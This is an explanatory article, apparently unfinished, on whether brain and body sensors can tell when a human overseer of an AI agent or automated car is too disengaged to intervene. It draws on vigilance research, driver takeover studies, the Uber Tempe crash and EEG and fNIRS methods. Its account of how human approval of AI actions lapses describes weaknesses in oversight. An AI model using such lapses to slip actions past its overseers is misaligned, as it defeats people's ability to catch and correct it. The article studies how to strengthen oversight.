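# Can brain and body measurements tell when a human overseer of an AI system is too disengaged to intervene?

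## What does it mean to be too disengaged to intervene?

People who supervise an automated system have to notice when it goes wrong and then step in. Both get harder as the system gets better, because a person with little to do gradually disengages from the task. Psychologists and engineers have studied this disengagement since the Second World War, first in radar operators, later in pilots and industrial plant staff, and more recently in drivers of cars that steer themselves. Researchers have recorded drivers' brain activity, heart rate, skin conductance and gaze to try to tell whether a driver could take back control. The same question now arises for an overseer, a person whose job is to watch an AI system and to stop, correct or overrule it when needed.

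One person might read a novel in a car on a motorway while the car steers and brakes. Another might sit at a desk while an AI agent edits files, and approve or refuse each step the agent proposes. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, worked like this by default in early 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described default settings under which every file change and every command needed the user's approval.

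According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of prompts asking for permission to act. Most of the prompts were probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so this fall compares different people and doesn't show the same people tiring. The testers were also not working on their own code, and Anthropic published the numbers to explain why an automated check was replacing the human one on most plans. The 17% is arguably more troubling than the fall, because about five in six testers who met the command early missed it, and a long session can't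 explain that.

### The handover

The rules are clearer for the driver. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the car in the example is at Level 3, or conditional automation. It drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may do other things but must take over when asked. Under the SAE standard, the driver is expected to stay "receptive" to requests to intervene, according to FAME's *Level 3* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, explains that drivers must watch both the road and the system the whole time at Levels 1 and 2, but don't have to watch either at Level 3.

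This freedom ends when the car issues a takeover request. Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves, the trigger can be an expected event, such as a motorway exit, or an unexpected one, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling off a truck. When the car issues the request, it must also shut off whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens. The time budget runs from the request to the moment when it is too late to act, and the takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate control action. If the driver does nothing, the car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop.

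All of this works only if the car detects the problem itself. In a silent failure, the automation goes wrong without warning, and the time budget starts running without the driver knowing. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) explained that even in a well-built system, automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is too big to correct. She advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A permission prompt from an AI agent does not meet that standard, because it looks much the same whether the command is harmless or ruinous.

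Bainbridge also saw that what we can ask of a human operator depends on the time available. If a process can keep running for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If it fails within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. Where engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Whether someone is too disengaged to intervene therefore depends on how soon they must act. The man with the novel may be able to deal with an exit two minutes away but not a truck tyre in the lane.

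### Awake, busy, engaged, aware, ready

Readiness is the likelihood that a person would intervene correctly and in time if they had to do so now. *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management*, a technical specification for Level 2 driving, divides it into the driver's availability, engagement in the driving task and intention to intervene. A driver who is fully able to brake may not intend to because they trust the car.

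Sensors do not record readiness directly. They pick up traces of other states, and everyday speech runs these together.

Arousal is the body's general state of activation, from drowsy to highly stressed. Unlike vigilance, it is not directed at anything in particular. Mental workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that current demands take up, so the same task imposes a higher workload on a novice than on an expert. Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, call workload easy to quantify but hard to define, and note that performance, self-report and physiological measures can give conflicting results for the same person. Task engagement is effort directed at the task's goals. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

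Arousal, workload, engagement and situation awareness can vary separately. For example, a driver absorbed in an email is wide awake, has a considerable workload and is thoroughly engaged in the email, but has almost no situation awareness of the road.

A person can also be working hard on the wrong problem. Dehais and colleagues discuss perseveration, which means continuing an action after it has stopped serving the goal. People in a burning building, for example, push a door that they need to pull. Flight crews press on with a landing in bad weather, and tend to put in more effort as the landing becomes less possible. Any measure of activity would be high for such a crew, because they are awake and under a heavy workload, but they need to abandon the landing.

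The third case is a person who pays close attention but still cannot judge what the machine produces. Bainbridge argued that this problem is inherent in supervising automation, and called the monitor's job "an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more dimensions and more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The monitor can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. But the computer is often there because human judgement was not good enough, so it is unclear why the monitor's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

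A loud alarm would help the email reader. It might well not help the flight crew, because people under heavy demands sometimes don't hear alarms, and the third person would still be puzzled.

### Mackworth's clock

The oldest research on the subject concerns a more familiar kind of disengagement. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay looking for faint blips from German submarines. They were trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

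Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. Observers spent two hours watching a clock-like hand move in regular steps across a blank white background, and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council report, says that accuracy had fallen by about 10 percent after half an hour and declined more slowly over the rest of the session. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. Later experiments found that at least half of the final loss usually comes within the first 15 minutes. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

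Bainbridge drew on this work for her claim that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her claim is stronger than the data support, because Mackworth's observers got worse at catching signals but still caught most of what they had caught before.

An observer who starts missing more signals may have become worse at telling them from non-signals, or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of signals reported, F is the share of non-signals wrongly reported, and z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Suppose an observer starts with 85% hits and 5% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 2.7. An hour later, hits have fallen to 75%. If false alarms have also fallen, to just over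 2%, d′ is unchanged, which means the observer detects signals as well as before but needs more evidence to report one.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes two of the first studies to use this method, both from 1963, which came to opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers' criterion became stricter but their sensitivity did not fall, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity did fall. The dispute continues, partly because false alarms in most such tasks are so rare that they have no room to drop, which makes a stricter criterion look like lost sensitivity. Some observers may also stop looking for a while. A re-analysis of 30 studies suggested that people begin by expecting too many signals and adjust as they learn how rare the signals are. An overseer who has learned that 97 prompts in 100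 get a yes may be adjusting in much the same way. That would be hard to detect with sensors, because the overseer could be as awake as before.

There are two rival families of theories about why people get worse at monitoring over time. One holds that watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources, which the watcher cannot restore during the task, and that lapses begin as those resources run low. In support, performance often declines more steeply on harder tasks, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse. The other holds that monotony makes people bored, so they respond automatically and their minds wander. In support, people have done worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, they report more off-task thoughts as time passes, and making the task more varied can help. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) applies this second view to partially automated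 cars, where drivers face monotonous roads and have very little to do.

The two accounts call for opposite remedies, since an exhausted watcher needs relief and a bored one needs something to do. Both may be partly right. Hemmerich and colleagues report an experiment in which performance fell under low and high mental load but held steady in between, though they note that the result does not always replicate. Another proposal is that mental resources stay constant but the control that keeps them on the task weakens. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation is enough, and the evidence supports this.

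Peter Hancock has argued that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters give a pointless monitoring task to people who have no stake in it. Radiologists reading mammograms, for instance, showed no loss of sensitivity over time. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur in automated driving and military surveillance, which seems enough to show that the problem exists outside the laboratory, even if it isn't universal. They also warn that the smooth curve of decline describes groups and that individuals rarely follow it, so a device judging one overseer at one moment cannot rely only on how long that person has been watching.

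### Out of the loop

Researchers describe people as "out of the loop" when they no longer follow what the automation is doing and are slow or unable to resume control. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) studied air traffic controllers in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*. They write that being out of the loop includes poor attention, lost situation awareness and lost skill, and they attribute these problems to the change from acting on a process to watching it.

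Bainbridge's irony explains why good automation makes this worse. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which tends to include emergencies. Meanwhile, the operator's manual skills decline from lack of practice. The operator also loses track of what the process is doing. In plants run by hand, Bainbridge noted, people might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly hasn't had that time, and needs more skill than usual because something is already wrong. Keeping a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Long reliability also leads to automation complacency, which is checking a system less than one should because it has worked so far.

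Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents. Users approve so many prompts that they stop reading them closely, and experienced programmers come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence consists of programmers' own accounts, but the mechanism is the one Bainbridge described. It affects both attention, which can lapse and return within a minute, and skill, which declines over months. A person who has lost the skill can still look alert.

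### From a sensor to an intervention

Anyone who claims that a sensor can tell when an overseer is too disengaged is relying on a chain with four links:

sensor signal → inferred mental state → readiness → successful intervention

Each can fail even when the others don't. The signal may be poor. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and clenching the jaw can obscure that activity. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen near the scalp, but some of those changes occur in the skin rather than the brain.

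Even a clean signal may not identify a person's mental state. A faster heartbeat, for example, may reflect effort, alarm or coffee. Hemmerich and colleagues treat vigilance as a hidden state that researchers can infer from measurements but not reduce to them, and the same surely applies to workload and engagement. An experiment in which brain activity rises with the difficulty of a task tests only the inference from measurement to mental state, not later ones, such as whether the person can intervene.

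An inference about an overseer's mental state can also be correct but be a poor guide to whether they are ready to intervene. The flight crew, for example, is fully engaged in a hopeless landing.

Finally, readiness is the likelihood of intervening successfully, so the outcome of a single event may not reflect it. An alert driver may meet a hazard that leaves no time for anyone to react. A sleeping driver may come to no harm because the car stops by itself, and researchers who counted only crashes would record that as a success.

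## What happens when drivers are asked to take back control?

Suppose a car beeps at the man reading a novel on the motorway because two crashed vehicles are blocking the lane ahead. He has to notice the beep, understand what it means, look up, drop the book, and move his hands to the wheel and his feet to the pedals. He also has to work out where the other cars are and how fast they are moving, decide whether to brake or change lanes, do it, and steady the car afterwards. He can do some of these things at the same time, such as looking at the traffic while reaching for the wheel.

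Researchers time several points in this sequence, including when drivers first glance away from the book, when their eyes return to the road and when their hands return to the wheel. Takeover time ends with the first deliberate control action, which experimenters often define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note that the time drivers need to position their hands and feet varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Most of the variation in takeover time would then come from working out what is going on and what to do.

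Takeover time does not show whether the driver's first action was good. A startled driver who yanks the wheel after one second gets a better score than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes smoothly after three. Several experimenters have seen drivers with little time or a high mental workload respond quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. So researchers also measure the quality of a takeover, for example by how hard the driver braked or how close the car came to a collision. These measures can conflict, because braking hard can keep the car further from a collision. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in use and no agreed standard.

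### How long drivers take

The broadest evidence on speed comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The paper analysed them in three ways. The first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is the best test of cause and effect, but only 4 to 17 experiments were available for each comparison. The second looked for correlations across all the experiments, which can mislead because the experiments differed in design. The third used a statistical model that included all the data and allowed for differences between experiments.

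The average takeover times ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it doesn't mean that those drivers needed 20 seconds. The comparisons within experiments gave these differences:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget rather than a short one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
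| Eyes closed beforehand rather than alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic rather than none | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task rather than no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request rather than no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover rather than the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration rather than by sight alone | −1.41 s |

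The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of request each come from five or fewer experiments. In all three analyses, urgent situations shortened takeover time and handheld devices lengthened it. Visual tasks slowed drivers somewhat, but listening tasks and purely mental ones had no clear effect. This is a problem for judging readiness from brain measurements, because having their hands full seems to delay drivers more than being mentally occupied does.

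Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on how quickly drivers took back control, even though some experiments compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. This is surprising, since older people are slower in simple reaction tests. The direction of the difference varied between experiments. In one that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers with no other task and little traffic took 2.41 seconds on average and younger ones took 2.58. In another, with a less urgent takeover and drivers who had been reading, the older group took 4.33 seconds and the younger group took 3.61.

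### Able to act, or willing to wait

Zhang and colleagues explain several of these results by distinguishing a driver's ability to act quickly from the motivation to do so. The psychologist Heikki Summala drew this distinction in a review of ordinary braking. In his words, "it is not always necessary to react as soon as possible". Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by responding promptly even when there is no hurry, or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

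Drivers can therefore be slow to take over because they are disengaged or because they are being careful, and response time alone doesn't show which. A system trained to predict slow takeovers from bodily signals might partly be learning to recognise caution.

Some of the link between short time budgets and fast takeovers may also come from excluding the slowest drivers. A driver who has three seconds before a collision cannot successfully take over at five seconds, and experimenters leave people who never respond out of the average. The averages therefore make drivers look quicker than they are.

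Average takeover times don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation, meaning that in conditions where drivers were slower on average, they also differed more from one another. A condition that adds one second to the average may therefore add much more than a second for the slowest drivers. But a crash may involve someone far outside the usual range, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot establish how likely a crash is or what time budget would be safe.

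### How much time is enough

Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first action to steer around the hazard and steady the car. One experiment in the review gave drivers time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, and their average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds respectively. Drivers given 15 seconds acted about a second later than those given 3, but had almost 12 seconds left, compared with less than one. Longer budgets can therefore make takeovers slower but safer, because drivers spend some of the extra time looking around before they act and still have more time for a gentle manoeuvre.

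Many experimenters give drivers seven seconds to take over, following a 2013 study by Christian Gold and colleagues, although drivers in that study had poor situation awareness even with seven seconds. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds on the road, according to Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*. The experiments listed in that review led to recommended budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate that these allow an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. In 8 of the 11 experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the 6-second average partly reflects how long the tested budgets were.

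Giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. They may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, particularly if they can't see anything wrong. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as drivers get more time and then slowly getting worse. Their measure of outcomes includes comfort and efficiency, and they expect safety to plateau at a high level rather than fall sharply. They also describe the experiments that would test this hypothesis. Drivers' preferences vary too. In one study, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

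One proposed solution is an adaptive time budget, in which the car would estimate how long this driver needs in this situation, add a buffer and time the request accordingly. This is possible only if the car can detect the problem in advance, as with roadworks or the end of a motorway. Liang's dissertation excludes sudden obstacles, which call for an automatic response. Bainbridge made much the same distinction for process plants.

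### Busy minds and busy roads

Newer experiments have varied both the driver's non-driving task and the traffic. Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, had 57 drivers take over nine times each in a simulator, with seven seconds allowed each time. Before each request, the drivers watched a blue box move around a screen. In the harder versions, they pressed a button when the box returned to where it had been one or two steps earlier. The road had 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre.

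After each takeover, drivers rated how demanding it had been and how capable they had felt. The researchers subtracted demand from capability to get what they call perceived spare capacity. When they averaged the takeover times at each level of spare capacity, the results fell almost on a straight line:

average takeover time in seconds = 3.01 − 0.33 × spare capacity

Takeovers were about a third of a second faster for each extra point of spare capacity. The correlation was −0.98 for averages, but spare capacity explained only about 13% of the variation in individual takeovers. Thirteen driver characteristics, including age, experience and trust in automation, explained about 1%. Drivers also gave their ratings after the event, so those who had just handled a takeover badly may have rated themselves as less capable because of it.

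Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested more ordinary distractions in *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*. Eighteen drivers listened to music, watched entertainment videos, or read news and summarised it aloud, on simulated motorways and city streets. They took back control more slowly in the city than on the motorway, by about 0.7 standard deviations of the differences between each driver's own results. On the same scale, takeover times differed by about 0.5 between news and music, and by less than 0.1 between news and video. Drivers also tended to look back at the road more slowly after the news task.

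Liu and colleagues conclude that summarising news caused the longest delays, but in the city the delays were slightly longer with video. After they discarded invalid data, only 12 or 13 drivers remained in these comparisons. The experiment supports the view that complicated roads and absorbing tasks both slow drivers down, but it is too small to show whether video or summarising news delays them more.

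### Expecting the request

Participants in most of these experiments know that a takeover is coming. In the 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues, participants had ten minutes of practice, and each request came within a minute of the automation starting. A commuter may go months without an unexpected request. In 92 of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, the same people went through more than one condition, and people were about a second faster the second time. Researchers can't easily avoid this because they need repeated trials to get reliable estimates, but repetition can make participants highly practised in responding to a few kinds of failure, as *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* points out.

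Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Simulators pose no physical danger, so participants may respond less urgently than they would on the road. Responses are faster in the available road data. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, compared with 2.72 seconds in the pooled experiments. However, the manufacturers' figures came from test drives of autonomous cars in California. The people behind the wheel presumably knew that they had to watch the system, so the figures are a poor guide to how quickly a driver who was reading would take over.

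The choice of participants also matters. University simulators tend to attract students, while companies with more realistic simulators more often recruit middle-aged drivers. The drives are often short. In *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, for example, students and research staff drove for ten minutes at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that the changes they saw might take longer to appear in a real car. Many experimenters did not report drowsiness or time spent in automated mode, so Zhang and colleagues could not analyse either, though these are two of the conditions in which an overseer seems most likely to disengage.

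### Forty minutes of watching

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton's *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) used a longer drive, in which participants spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car watching for road hazards that the automation might not handle. Nobody asked them to take over, so they had to notice each hazard themselves. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and reacted more slowly as time passed. In a follow-up, the ability to respond to hazards fell by as much as 21% over 40 minutes, according to the trade magazine Auto Dealer Today (2019).

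This resembles the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's observers, and it is more like watching an AI agent for mistakes than responding to a takeover request is. Participants found the monitoring demanding and stressful, which fits the theory that watching is hard work. So a person can report a high workload while missing more and more of what they are supposed to catch.

The experiment was still a simulation, and hazards were probably more frequent than on most real drives, but other research points the same way. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes a study of people using production cars from Volvo, Tesla, Nissan and Cadillac. Their vigilance fell further in Level 2 mode than in manual driving, though the size of the effect varied considerably between the cars. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people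 who kept to their usual sleep schedules felt sleepier, had more involuntary transitions to sleep and reacted more slowly with an automated drive than with a manual one.

Supervising may also change how people respond to hazards even before they get tired. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most participants responded early when they were driving, but tended to wait and react when the car was driving.

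### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The safety operator behind the wheel had to watch the road the whole time, unlike a driver at Level 3. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the final seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

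The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and ignored her earlier positions each time. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system to then hold back hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take control. After that second, the system still would not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if it could prevent a crash, not just to soften one.

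About six seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up with about one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She responded about a second after looking up, well under the 2.72-second average in the pooled experiments, but the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop even under maximum braking. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

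The investigators ruled out fatigue and inexperience. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the automation on. She spent nearly a third of the final trip looking down, and on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road she had kept her eyes down for 26.5 seconds. The board called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Unlike Mackworth's observers, who lapsed while trying to watch, the operator chose to look at something else, though dozens of uneventful trips may have made that feel safe.

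The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of safety as a contributing one. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. Detecting the operator's disengagement didn't require a brain sensor, because a camera inside the car recorded her looking down, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the videos.

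## What do brain and body sensors measure, and how fast?

The camera in the Uber test car recorded a woman looking down. Many lapses are harder to see, and people are poor judges of their own. *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* (Lohani, Payne and Strayer, 2019) describes a study in which drivers said their vigilance had improved by the end of a three-hour drive, although their heart rate and brain activity suggested it had declined.

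Sensors could provide an independent check, but researchers have not found a signal that reliably tracks one mental state and no other. Each signal also has its own delay, which matters when a driver has seven seconds to take over.

### Voltages on the scalp

An EEG electrode records a voltage that comes mainly from pyramidal cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A pyramidal cell produces a small voltage when it receives signals from other cells. These cells stand side by side at right angles to the skull, so their voltages add up when many of them are active together. The sum reaches the scalp almost instantly, but the skull blurs it, so EEG shows the timing of a change in activity much more precisely than its location.

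The voltage fluctuates at many speeds at once. Software calculates the signal's power at each frequency, and researchers add up the power within bands.

| Band | Frequency | Tends to rise with |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 4–8 Hz | Mental workload, but also drowsiness |
| Alpha | 8–13 Hz | Relaxation, closed eyes, withdrawal of attention |
| Beta | 13–30 Hz | Alertness and active thinking |

These limits follow Ismail and Karwowski (2020), *Applications of EEG indices for the quantification of human cognitive performance*, though other researchers set them slightly differently. Theta is hard to interpret because it can rise when a person is working hard or falling asleep. Researchers studying workload focus on theta from the front of the head.

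The engagement index combines the three bands:

engagement index = beta / (alpha + theta)

The EEG engagement index is power in the beta band divided by the combined power in the alpha and theta bands. NASA researchers proposed it in the 1990s as a signal for switching a task between a person and an autopilot. If a driver's EEG has a power of 9 in beta, 10 in alpha and 8 in theta, the index is 9 / 18, or 0.5. If the driver's attention drifts, beta might fall to 6 and alpha rise to 16 while theta stays at 8, which lowers the index to 6 / 24, or 0.25.

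The formula can also hide a change in brain activity. If the driver starts a hard mental task instead, theta might rise from 8 to 12 while alpha falls from 10 to 6. Their sum is still 18, so the index changes only if beta does. If the drifting driver clenches her jaw, the muscles add electrical activity at beta frequencies. An extra 6 units would bring her index back up to 0.5, even though she is no more attentive.

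Lohani and colleagues report a related criticism, that such ratios combine bands that come from different parts of the brain and change differently over time. Researchers also disagree about what a rise in alpha means in a driver. Many have treated it as a sign of fatigue, but one group argues that on a monotonous road it reflects an undemanding task and a driver who is paying less attention.

EEG responds within milliseconds, but the engagement index takes longer because estimating the power in a frequency band requires a stretch of signal. In *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2026) give 30 seconds as the typical length, and 3 seconds as an alternative for researchers who want to see faster changes. A shorter stretch makes the estimate noisier.

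EEG can also measure the brain's response to a particular kind of event. Researchers average the EEG recorded after many similar events, so that unrelated activity cancels out. One peak in the average, called the P3b, shrinks when people pay less attention to the event. Strayer and Drews found that drivers had a smaller P3b in response to brake lights ahead when they were talking on a mobile phone. The P3b seems closer to readiness than alpha power is, because it measures the response to something the driver has to notice. But researchers need many brake lights to get one clear average, so the P3b can't show whether a driver has just missed one.

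EEG also picks up eye movements, other muscle activity and interference from electrical equipment. Attaching the electrodes takes time, although newer wireless headsets with dry electrodes are quicker to set up. Some studies of sleep-deprived people found that EEG added nothing to other ways of detecting drowsiness.

### Light through the forehead

fNIRS measures blood oxygen with near-infrared light, which passes through skin and bone. A source on the scalp emits the light, and a detector picks up some of it about 3 cm away. Balters, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *A Methodological Review of fNIRS in Driving Research*, describe the light's path through the outer brain as banana-shaped. The light reaches only a few centimetres below the scalp, so fNIRS cannot record deeper parts of the brain.

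Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs some of the light on the way. How much it absorbs depends on the wavelength and on whether it is carrying oxygen. *Steering through Time* (Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study of 38 drivers, used wavelengths of 730 and 850 nanometres. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs nearly three times as much light as haemoglobin with oxygen at 730 nanometres, but about two-thirds as much at 850.

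The modified Beer–Lambert law connects the change in light to the change in blood:

ΔA(λ) = [ε_HbO(λ) × ΔHbO + ε_HbR(λ) × ΔHbR] × d × DPF(λ)

- λ is the wavelength of the light.
- ΔA is the change in absorption, equal to log₁₀(I₀ / I), where I₀ is the brightness at the detector at the start and I is the brightness now.
- ΔHbO and ΔHbR are the changes in the concentration of haemoglobin with and without oxygen.
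- ε_HbO and ε_HbR are extinction coefficients, which express how strongly each form absorbs light at that wavelength.
- d is the distance between the source and the detector.
- DPF is the differential pathlength factor, which corrects for the light's zigzag route. With a typical factor of 6, light that ends up 3 cm away has travelled about 18 cm.

The equation has two unknowns, ΔHbO and ΔHbR, so solving it takes measurements at two wavelengths. If HbO rises by 1 unit and HbR falls by 0.3, as might happen in an active part of the brain, absorption changes by 0.39 × 1 − 1.10 × 0.3 = 0.06 at 730 nanometres and by 1.06 × 1 − 0.69 × 0.3 = 0.85 at 850. These figures use the coefficients from Hakiminejad and colleagues and leave out the path length. The detector therefore receives almost the same amount of light at 730 and noticeably less at 850. Software solves the two equations together to work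 back from these readings to the changes in HbO and HbR.

Hakiminejad and colleagues subtracted the average of the previous ten seconds, so their results are changes from that baseline rather than absolute levels. A driver who was already disengaged during those ten seconds might therefore show no change.

The delay comes from the blood vessels. Active neurons use more oxygen, and nearby vessels widen in response. The extra blood brings more oxygen than the neurons use, so HbO rises while HbR falls. The change usually takes five seconds or more to peak and longer to fade, and a faster detector can't speed it up. *Investigating Brain Connectivity and Information Flow in Mental Workload* (Qaremohammadlou and Shamsollahi, 2025) analysed EEG and fNIRS recordings of the same 26 people, using 10 seconds of EEG after each stimulus but 30 seconds of fNIRS to allow for the slower response.

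The light also has to cross the scalp twice, and blood flow there varies with heartbeat, breathing and blood pressure. A fright could therefore change the signal in a way that looks like brain activity. One remedy is to put an extra detector about 1 cm from the source. The light it receives has passed mostly through the scalp, so researchers can use it to estimate the scalp's contribution and remove it from the main signal.

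Yücel, Luke and colleagues (2025) point out in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* that hair and skin also affect signal quality. Hair blocks light and keeps the sensor from sitting flat, and darker skin absorbs more light. Researchers often check the sensor's contact with the scalp by looking for the heartbeat, which should appear at both wavelengths. They discard channels where the two readings don't match well enough. A device may therefore work worse for some overseers than for others, whatever their mental state.

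Head movements can shift fNIRS sensors, and a tighter cap reduces this but becomes uncomfortable. Sunlight can also reach the detectors. Balters and colleagues reviewed 48 fNIRS studies of driving, only nine of which took place on real roads. In eight of the 48, researchers told participants to avoid moving their heads, which real drivers can't do.

### Heart and skin

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, which spikes sharply with each beat. Heart rate is the number of beats per minute, and heart rate variability is how much the time between beats changes. A common measure of variability, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between one interval and the next. If three successive intervals last 800, 840 and 810 milliseconds, the differences are 40 and −30, and RMSSD is √((1,600 + 900) / 2), or about 35 milliseconds. Researchers need far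 more than three intervals and usually record for at least one to five minutes.

Heart rate tends to rise with workload and stress and to fall with drowsiness. In an on-road study, Tesla drivers had lower heart rates when the car was partly driving itself than when they drove manually. Heart rate variability tends to change in the opposite direction, but less reliably. Lohani and colleagues describe a motorway study in which heart rate clearly distinguished drivers with an extra mental task from those without one, but several measures of variability did not.

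Breathing, posture and smoking also affect the heart. Heart rate variability may rise because a task has become easier or because the person has given up on a difficult one. An overseer's employer would want to respond differently in each case.

RMSSD also varies more between people than within one person over time. Hakiminejad and colleagues measured it during sleep in 37 people who wore wristbands for a week, and about 82% of the variation was between people. A value that is normal for one overseer could be a warning sign in another, so a monitor would need each person's usual range as a baseline. Wristbands add error because they detect the pulse with light, which gives a rounded wave instead of the sharp spike of an ECG. Their results are similar to an ECG's when people are at rest, but not when they are under stress.

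Skin conductance depends on sweat. A device passes a tiny current between two electrodes, usually on the hand, and records how easily it flows. Sweat glands respond to the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. Researchers measure the slowly changing level of conductance and brief rises, which begin one to three seconds after an event. Some people don't show these rises.

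On real roads, skin conductance rose step by step in young, middle-aged and older drivers as researchers gave them harder listening tasks. But it also rises with anxiety. In one simulator study, people had higher skin conductance when the car drove itself than when they drove it, possibly because they didn't trust the automation. A device that treated high conductance as a sign of attention to the road might therefore wrongly classify a worried driver as ready to take over.

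### The eyes

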